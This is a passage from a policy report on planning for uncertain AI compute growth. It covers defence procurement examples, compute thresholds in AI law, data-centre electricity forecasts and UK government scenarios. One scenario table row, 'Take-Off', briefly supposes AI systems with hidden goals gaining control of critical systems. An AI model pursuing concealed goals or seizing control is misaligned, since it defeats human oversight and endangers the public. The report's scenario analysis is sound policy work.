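The range of forecasts matters for equipment that runs AI, such as a drone that finds its own targets, and for equipment that a rival's AI could help to defeat. Much other equipment, such as artillery shells, would work equally well however many chips the world has. Generous and colleagues use codebreaking as an example of how computing power could substitute for scarce experts. They estimate that a team of six mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars.

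### When science speeds up unevenly

Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning depends on a country's weapons development keeping pace with the science available to its rivals. They expect AI to speed up that science, but by very different amounts in different fields.

In three scientific fields, AI has produced results that older trends would have put decades away. In protein-structure prediction, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. Faster hardware alone would not have achieved that gain until about 2045. In materials science, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, whereas researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

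These cases show that sudden jumps can happen, but not how often. Generous and colleagues chose them because they were successes, and a fair estimate would also include the fields where AI has made little difference so far. All three also have plentiful data and clear ways to check an answer, which many military problems lack.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, applies the same idea to submarines. Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper. In its scenario, by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress. By 2040 the science would reach a level that the old pace would not have reached until 2130, fifty years after the last Columbia submarines are due to retire. Missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, so such a breakthrough could undermine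 their purpose.

The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten, which Pruet and colleagues suppose rather than forecast. Their figures imply retirement in about 2080. If sensing advanced ten times as fast from 2030, it would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2035, before an average weapons programme could deliver a replacement. If it advanced only twice as fast, that would happen in 2055, leaving time for two average programmes in a row.

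A rival would also need time to turn a scientific advance into a working sensor network. It would have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and train people to use them, and its own procurement may be slow. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it. The submarine example therefore probably overstates how soon the danger would arrive, even if the science moved ten times as fast.

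### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, a US research institute, developed for the Army. The Army had been planning thirty years ahead by extrapolating trends, and RAND's team argued that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. The method starts with an existing plan and looks for the assumptions it depends on. The right-hand column below applies it to a hypothetical submarine plan.

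| Step | What planners do | Submarine example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find important assumptions | List the beliefs about the future that would force major changes to the plan if they were false | No rival can track the submarines before 2080 |
| 2. Find the vulnerable ones | Look for plausible events within the planning period that would break them | AI greatly speeds up undersea sensing |
| 3. Set signposts | Choose events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening | A navy's own tests track a quiet submarine at twice today's range |
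| 4. Take shaping actions | Act to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better | Make the submarines quieter |
| 5. Take hedging actions | Replan as though the assumption had failed, then do what is needed now to keep good options open | Keep designs for other missile launchers ready |

After finishing the first two steps, planners can do the last three in any order. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of an unreliable car that someone needs for a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and joining an auto club that would rescue a stranded driver is a hedging action.

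Dewar's teams often found that planners had never noticed their most important assumption. In 1987 they found that a proposed US military doctrine took for granted that the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable, but once it was written down, the drafters changed the doctrine to make clear how much depended on it.

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from deliberate deception. Published estimates of training compute are a poor signpost on both counts, because companies disclose few figures and a rival government could hide its largest runs. Tests of what AI systems can do, or satellite images of data centres, would be harder to fake. A signpost must also give enough warning. If a replacement takes 12 years to deliver, one that appears three years before the danger is of little use unless planners have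 already prepared a faster response.

Dewar and colleagues admit that the method can't be proven to work. Planners who use it will also miss any danger that none of them thinks of.

### Robust decision making and capabilities-based planning

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They use computers to examine far more futures than a planning team could discuss, and demonstrate this approach, called robust decision making, on sustainable development. Popper (2022) applies it to security policy in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, a chapter for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

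An analyst uses a simulation to estimate how one or more candidate plans would perform under thousands of combinations of the uncertain inputs. For a plan to defend bases against drones, these inputs might include how fast computing power grows, how fast rivals adopt AI and how long procurement delays last. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common. Perhaps nearly all occur when compute grows more than 4-fold a year and delivery takes more than ten years. Planners can then change the plan to cope with that combination, for example by buying the computers last, and test it again.

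The analyst can start without an agreed probability for each future. People who disagree about compute growth can still agree on which conditions would make a plan fail, and then argue about whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. But the simulation can only show failures that its equations allow, so a poor model of how drones attack bases would give misleading results however many times the analyst ran it.

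The Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning in its 2001 defence review. Older plans sized the armed forces for wars against particular countries. Under the newer method, planners list the tasks that forces must be able to do, such as finding a submarine, and the wide range of conditions in which they might have to do them. They estimate how well current and planned forces would perform each task, identify the shortfalls, and compare ways of filling them within a fixed budget, because without one every new scenario becomes a reason to buy something.

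Flexible requirements for AI equipment would specify, for example, how quickly and reliably a ship must identify a submarine, without naming the processor or AI model. GAO has criticised the Pentagon for fixing detailed requirements years in advance, which risks delivering equipment that is already obsolete. One example is OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, which the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling in late 2025 after more than 13 years and over $7 billion. AI had nothing to do with that failure, so the case for flexible requirements doesn't depend on any forecast of computing power.

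### An illustrative purchase

Suppose a navy wants an AI system that identifies submarines from the sounds its ships pick up. The first version could enter service in five years, and the navy would need it for 15 years after that. Each year of useful service is worth $1 billion. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Low, central and high growth are three of the paths from the earlier scenario range, in which training compute rises 270-fold, 76,000-fold or 9.8 million-fold in ten years. The navy has three options:

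- **Fixed system.** It costs $6 billion and can't be changed later. Rivals use better AI to disguise their submarines, so it stays useful for 15 years with low growth, 8 with central growth and 3 with high growth.
- **Delayed purchase.** The navy waits four years and then buys a system that suits the conditions, which leaves 11 years of service. This costs $6 billion with low or central growth, and $3 billion with high growth because commercial AI can by then do most of the work.
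- **Upgradable system.** It costs $7 billion at first because the ships need spare power, extra cooling and standard connections. The navy then replaces the computers once, twice or three times, depending on growth, at $1 billion each time.

An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best option's result in the same future. The table shows the value of service minus total cost, in billions of dollars.

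| Option | Low growth | Central growth | High growth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15 − 6 = 9 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 11 |
| Delayed | 11 − 6 = 5 | 11 − 6 = 5 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 4 |
| Upgradable | 15 − 8 = 7 | 15 − 9 = 6 | 15 − 10 = 5 | 3 |

With high growth, the fixed system loses $3 billion while the delayed purchase gains $8 billion, so the regret from choosing the fixed system is $11 billion. The upgradable system is the best choice only with central growth, but it is never more than $3 billion worse than the best choice.

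### When waiting is worth its cost

Compared with the upgradable system, waiting saves $2 billion with low growth, $3 billion with central growth and $7 billion with high growth, but it leaves the navy without the equipment for four years. If a year of service is worth $1 billion, the lost service is worth $4 billion, and waiting is better only with high growth. If the navy faces an urgent threat and a year of service is worth $2 billion, the loss is $8 billion, which is more than waiting saves at any of the three growth rates. If a year is worth only $0.6 billion, the loss is $2.4 billion, and waiting is better with central or high growth. Waiting then also has the lowest maximum regret, at $2.4 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the upgradable system.

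The example overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that the navy knows what to buy after four years. By then, training compute would have grown about 23-fold on the low path, 310-fold on the central one and 625-fold on the high one. The navy could probably rule out low growth, but the other two paths would differ by only a factor of two, which is within the error of a typical compute estimate.

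Waiting also does little to reduce uncertainty if delivery is slow. Under the random-walk formula, a 2026 forecast for 2038 has a range of about 150 either way. Waiting until 2030 would narrow that range to about 35, but a 12-year programme started in 2030 would deliver in 2042, for which the range would still be about 100 either way. Shortening the programme reduces the uncertainty much more than postponing it does.

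GAO's findings suggest that shorter programmes are possible but hard to achieve. The Pentagon's rapid pathway is meant to take no more than five years, yet 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. For AI equipment, the navy might do best to start straight away on the parts that take longest to build, such as the hull and power supply, and choose the computers as late as possible.

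### Can a wide range justify any plan?

A wide range of forecasts can still help planners choose between systems, even when each system does best somewhere in that range. The navy's three growth paths end up 36,000-fold apart after ten years, but together they strongly favour the upgradable system over the fixed one. The fixed system is better by $2 billion with low growth, but worse by $4 billion with central growth and by $8 billion with high growth. Even if high growth were impossible, the navy would have to be more than two-thirds sure of low growth for the fixed system to be the better bet.

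The sceptic is right about the largest-regret rule, though, because adding one extreme future can change which option it selects. Suppose the navy adds a future in which, within four years, new sensors make its ships too vulnerable to use. In that future, the navy would have spent nothing if it had waited, but would have wasted $7 billion if it had bought the upgradable system. The rule would then select waiting, however unlikely that future was.

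Rough probabilities help to limit this problem. If low, central and high growth have chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, the upgradable system gains an average of $6 billion, waiting gains $5.75 billion and the fixed system gains $2.5 billion. A 4% chance of the extra future would put waiting ahead of upgrading, but no probability close to 4% would make the fixed system competitive. So even with such a wide range of forecasts, planners can reject the fixed system fairly confidently, though the two flexible options are nearly tied.

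### The price of hedging

Hedging can also yield less than committing to the most likely case. If growth is low, the navy gets nothing for the extra $2 billion it paid for an upgradable system. If the chances of low, central and high growth are 80%, 15% and 5%, the fixed system yields $7.35 billion on average and the upgradable one $6.75 billion. But if the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, the upgradable system yields more, at $6.5 billion against $5.7 billion, even though low growth is still the most likely case.

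The objection therefore holds for a planner with good reason to be very confident. But few forecasters of AI computing have a track record that would support 80% confidence in a single ten-year path.

Some hedges carry risks as well as financial costs. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single AI breakthrough could disarm the United States, but they acknowledge that this might start a destabilising arms race. They also note that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear, which is a reason to look first for cheap hedges such as spare power and standard connections.

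### What defence ministries do now

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study where AI is heading. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by April 1, 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse the expected path of advanced AI "across multiple time horizons", including the infrastructure it will need, and assess what rivals might do. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

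The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The law doesn't set the length of the time horizons or require any probabilities, so the report could comply without including any forecast that anyone could later check for accuracy. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

The committee may also have little capacity to do its work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove neglect. But the law provides no dedicated staff or budget and requires only one meeting every three months, and the committee's senior members may delegate the work. Basumallik and colleagues also describe a separate Pentagon team that must write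 a standard test for the AI models the department uses. The team has until June 2027 to finish the test and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems, while companies release new frontier models many times a year.

Other parts of the Pentagon are understaffed or still changing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the chief AI office changed its name in November but kept the same mission. An amendment proposed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the department's chief AI officer a dedicated initiative to prepare for AGI.

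British and NATO foresight covers longer periods but much broader subjects. The British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) covers the period to 2055, and NATO's *Science & Technology Trends* (2025) covers the twenty years to 2045. Both treat AI as one of many forces that will affect security.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that governments have limited awareness of progress at the AI frontier. It says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, and recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on how to prepare. An average US weapons programme that began in 2026 would deliver its first equipment in 2038, near the end of that window.

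## What the uncertainty means for regulation and electricity planning

Lawmakers can usually amend rules about AI computing, but these rules go out of date quickly. Several laws impose extra duties on developers of any model whose training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP, known as a compute threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times that threshold, so the rule now covers models far smaller than the leading ones. The number of models it will cover in 2036 depends on how fast compute grows and how many companies train large models.

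### How many models a fixed threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. It projects the world's total AI compute, assumes that 30–40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the medians of 1,000 simulation runs with different inputs, and 90% ranges in brackets.

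| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All released so far above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All released so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| All released so far above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Released that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold rises by more each year. The median number within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, because that cut-off rises as the largest run grows.

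The ranges rest on little data. Kumar and Manning say that they often had only six data points for setting an input's range. One such input is the largest model's share of all training compute, which they let vary from 5% to 50%. For total growth, they combined two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. Their 90% ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from those years, which makes this a much weaker test than checking the ranges against past years left out of the fitting.

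Their medians follow a simple pattern. About 15 new models a year fall within each factor of ten below the largest run, so

new models above the threshold each year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ threshold)

If the largest run grows 5-fold in a year, it moves another 0.7 orders of magnitude above the threshold, and about ten more models cross the threshold than the year before. The table below applies this rule to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for three growth paths from the earlier scenario range.

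| Growth in the largest run, 2026–2036 | New models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036 |
|---|---|
| 270-fold | 51 |
| 76,000-fold | 88 |
| 9.8 million-fold | 119 |

The number of models differs only 2.3-fold between the paths, despite the huge gap in compute. The number of companies training large models matters more. Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 is 7 to 35 models within a factor of ten of the frontier, and on the middle path that range alone would put the 2036 figure between about 40 and 200. The true number would probably be higher, because their data come from a list of notable models that leaves out many small ones, and by 2036 a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would be small.

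Growth has a larger effect on which kinds of developer the law covers. If chips keep giving 49% more computing per dollar each year, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost less than $1 million in 2036. A threshold meant for a few giant companies would then cover start-ups and university laboratories. Better algorithms would also let developers train dangerous models with less computing than the threshold. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²² in ten years.

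### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission can change this threshold without new legislation, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act, which does not take effect until January 1, 2027, also uses 10²⁶ operations, and changing that figure would also require amending the law.

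The harm from covering too many models depends on what the law requires of developers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the two state laws as mainly transparency requirements, under which developers publish documents much like those they already produced voluntarily. An outdated threshold does less harm in these laws than in a law that required a licence.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which operations regulators count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that public estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model listed just below 10²⁵ FLOP in a public database may therefore exceed that figure under EU law.

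### Fixed, relative and reviewed thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to plan for, because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed it, but it is hard to correct. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock argue that the cost limit would have been more or less obsolete by then, and that changing it would have taken a new bill and many months.

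A relative threshold rises as the largest models grow. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and apply the rules to any new model within a factor of ten of it. The regulator's workload would stay fairly steady, but the rules would stop covering models that are no less dangerous than before. If the largest run grows 5-fold a year, the rules will stop covering new models the size of GPT-6 Astra in about 17 months. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, that will take about 30 months. A relative threshold makes sense if the main worry is capabilities that nobody has seen before. It makes much less sense if the worry is that a model can help someone build a weapon, since the existence of a larger model doesn't reduce that risk. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

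If an agency sets the threshold and reviews it on a schedule, the rule depends on a shorter forecast. By the formula above, a year without a review raises the number of models covered per year by about ten if compute grows 5-fold and by about six if it grows 2.5-fold, so even a bad growth forecast would make the agency's estimate wrong by only a few models. Winter and Bullock prefer this approach, but they acknowledge that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are, and that US courts have been limiting how much power Congress can delegate to agencies.

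Some critics would drop compute thresholds altogether, because compute is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more harmful than a huge one that writes advertisements. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts much of this criticism but argues that compute has practical advantages over other measures. Developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished model and may miss what the model can do. The article therefore recommends using a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

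That seems right for the next few years, while the most capable models are still among the largest. It will become less convincing if algorithms keep improving at the rates in Tadepalli's range, because a filter based on compute would then miss more and more of the models that matter.

### Forecasts of electricity demand

Electricity planners can't revise a power station every year, so they depend much more on long forecasts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used forecasts for data centres. Its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data centres' electricity consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. According to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026), the IEA's *World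 Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh.

Two central figures so close together can give a false impression of certainty. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) ties the November figure to the Stated Policies Scenario. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. It is one of several possible futures and has no stated probability. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that, in an earlier IEA analysis, demand could differ from the base case by as much as 45%, reaching about 4.4% of world consumption by 2035.

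A 45% difference is much smaller than the factor of 80 in the worked example for training compute, partly because data centres also run email, video and other services that grow more slowly than AI, and because chips keep getting more efficient. Shortages also limit how fast anyone can build, so the IEA considers very high growth less likely before 2030 than afterwards.

The AI part of the forecast is much less certain. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. If it kept rising 50% a year, it would grow 7.6-fold by then. The growth rate is hard to predict because it depends on two large changes that mostly offset each other: people give AI more work, and each task takes less energy. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If the amount of work grows 15-fold in a year while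 the energy per task falls 10-fold, electricity use rises by 50%. If the energy per task falls only 8-fold, electricity use rises by 88%.

The agency's forecasting record is mixed. Total data-centre demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projections. But Winter and Bullock note that it underestimated solar power for over a decade because it repeatedly expected growth to level off.

Lists of proposed projects are a worse guide. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Running at that level all year, they would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as the worldwide increase the IEA expects by 2030. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives about the same projected capacity for 93 large "AI factories". Most of the UK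 projects will therefore probably never be built at the proposed size, but a grid operator can't easily tell which ones will.

### Building too little or too much

If a utility builds too little, prices can rise for everyone on the local grid, and data centres have to wait, move or generate their own power. Self-generation is expensive. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. If a utility builds too much, its other customers usually pay for the partly unused plants and lines, unless special terms prevent this.

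Suppose a utility thinks new data centres in its region will need 2, 4 or 8 gigawatts, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each gigawatt of unused capacity costs $1 billion, and each gigawatt of missing capacity costs $2 billion. These numbers are illustrative, and the table gives the cost of each error in billions of dollars.

| Plan | Demand 2 GW | Demand 4 GW | Demand 8 GW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
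| Build 2 GW | 0 | 4 | 12 | 5.0 |
| Build 4 GW | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Build 8 GW | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Build 4 GW and prepare sites for 4 more | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

In the last plan, the utility spends $0.5 billion on land, permits and larger substations. If demand turns out to be high, it can add the other 4 gigawatts sooner, which halves the cost of the shortage.

A utility should build another gigawatt whenever the chance that customers will need it is greater than the cost of an unused gigawatt divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a gigawatt of shortage. Here a gigawatt of shortage costs twice as much as an unused one, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one-third. The chance of needing more than 4 gigawatts is 25%, so the utility should stop at 4 unless it can build in stages. If that chance were 40%, it should build all 8.

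The cost of an unused plant also depends on who else could use its power. Evans reports that many countries are turning to electrification after the energy crisis caused by the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz, so electric cars and cooling might use some of the spare power. A power line to a remote data centre would be harder to reuse. Kitson reports that gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States by 2030, so many of the spare plants there would burn gas.

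### Who carries the risk

Contracts can move the cost of a wrong forecast to the data centre company, which knows most about its own plans. Under a minimum-payment clause, the company pays for a fixed share of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. Suppose it reserves 4 gigawatts with an 80% minimum and uses only 2. It must pay for 3.2 gigawatts, so it covers $1.2 billion of the $2 billion cost of unused capacity, and other customers cover $0.8 billion. Without the clause, other customers would cover the full $2 billion.

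The clause discourages speculative requests, though it doesn't make the unused plant any cheaper. A company that has applied for the same data centre in three places has little reason to withdraw two of the applications if they cost nothing. If each one carries a payment of hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will probably keep only the one it intends to build.

Staged commitments go further by delaying part of the construction. The company might reserve 1 gigawatt now and confirm each further gigawatt three years before it needs it, with a deposit it loses if it pulls out. The utility then needs a good three-year forecast instead of a ten-year one, although this works only for equipment it can build in three years. The IEA also suggests "non-firm" connections, under which a data centre gets power sooner but agrees to use less when the grid is short of power. This makes building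 too little less harmful.

All these terms fail if the company can't pay. A collapse in AI investment would hit many data centres at once, just when their utilities most needed the minimum payments. Deposits and guarantees from parent companies help, but the largest technology companies can provide them more easily than new competitors can.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The British government prepares for such events with written scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and deliberately gives no likelihood for any of them. It updates a 2023 set, to which more than 70 experts contributed ideas. The 2023 team started with five major uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. This gave 32 combinations, and the team removed those that made no sense. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative among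 the remaining 13. The 2026 version uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Less disruption than expected |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Cheap, widely available models and much more misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | An economic boom with people still involved in most tasks |
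| Transformation Economy | Continues | Widespread job losses, with profits mostly going abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The scenarios can show differences that a numerical band can't. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, so they would be at the same height on a chart of AI progress. But one has good security and the other has serious misuse, and a government would need different policies for each. Slow Burn also includes a market crash in 2028, which an electricity regulator could use to test whether its data-centre contracts would survive one. Robust decision making similarly searches for conditions that would make a plan fail, but it uses thousands of simulations instead of five stories.

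However, nobody can use the scenarios alone to decide how much to spend. The utility in the example needed to know whether the chance of high demand was above or below one-third. The Government Office for Science argues, correctly, that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, but anyone who divides a budget between preparing for Slow Burn and preparing for Take-Off is still judging how likely each one is. Unless they write that judgement down, nobody can question it or check it later.

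Readers may also assume that five scenarios presented side by side are equally likely, though the experts had voted for variety. The report does include some judgements about likelihood. According to its key findings, a few companies are expected to keep dominating frontier AI, which suggests that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely futures. Departments could keep the scenarios and add their own rough probabilities, with reasons, whenever a decision depends on them.

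### Paying for information and keeping options open

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid strict rules on AI for now but spend heavily on preparing to make them. They assume a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, and argue that a government would need years to hire experts, set up secure ways to share information and learn to test models. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it will have to act without these preparations.

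Much of their plan consists of gathering information. Companies would report on their largest models to a government office, independent auditors would check their safety policies, and the law would protect employees who warn officials about serious risks. The burden could be small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

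Reports from developers could improve forecasts of computing power by filling in missing figures for the largest training runs and making the past growth rate clearer. But future shocks would still leave a wide range of possible outcomes, as in the earlier worked example, so governments also need flexible rules. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

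Their case for the spending is less careful. They say governments should accept almost any financial cost, since even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify it. That argument would support nearly every proposal with a small chance of helping, so a government can't use it to decide which to fund first.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar conclusion about planning from the spread of expert forecasts. Ord's own median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years ahead. Ord warns officials against picking whichever date in the range suits them, and against waiting for the uncertainty to go away. Waiting is dangerous because by the time the answer is clear, it may be too late for anything but a crude response.

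Planning only for the most likely date would also be a mistake. Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% later. A government that prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period. Ord recommends extra effort on early dates, because the world is least ready for them, along with slow projects, such as building new research fields, that would be useful if AI takes longer.

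A serious objection to keeping options open is that delay favours companies that are already building. The largest technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and each new data centre, long contract and business that comes to rely on AI makes a strict rule more expensive to introduce later. A government that waits keeps its legal power to act but may find that using it has become too costly or unpopular.

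Winter and Bullock partly answer this by telling people who want much stricter rules that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so preparation is the best policy available. This political point doesn't show that waiting is harmless. They use similar reasoning themselves when they oppose a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress would find it hard to reverse.

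The objection is strongest for decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model or building a power line that other customers must pay off over decades. Governments have good reason to set rules for such decisions before companies act. The objection is much weaker for a reporting threshold, where a year's delay might mean that a regulator receives ten reports too many or too few.
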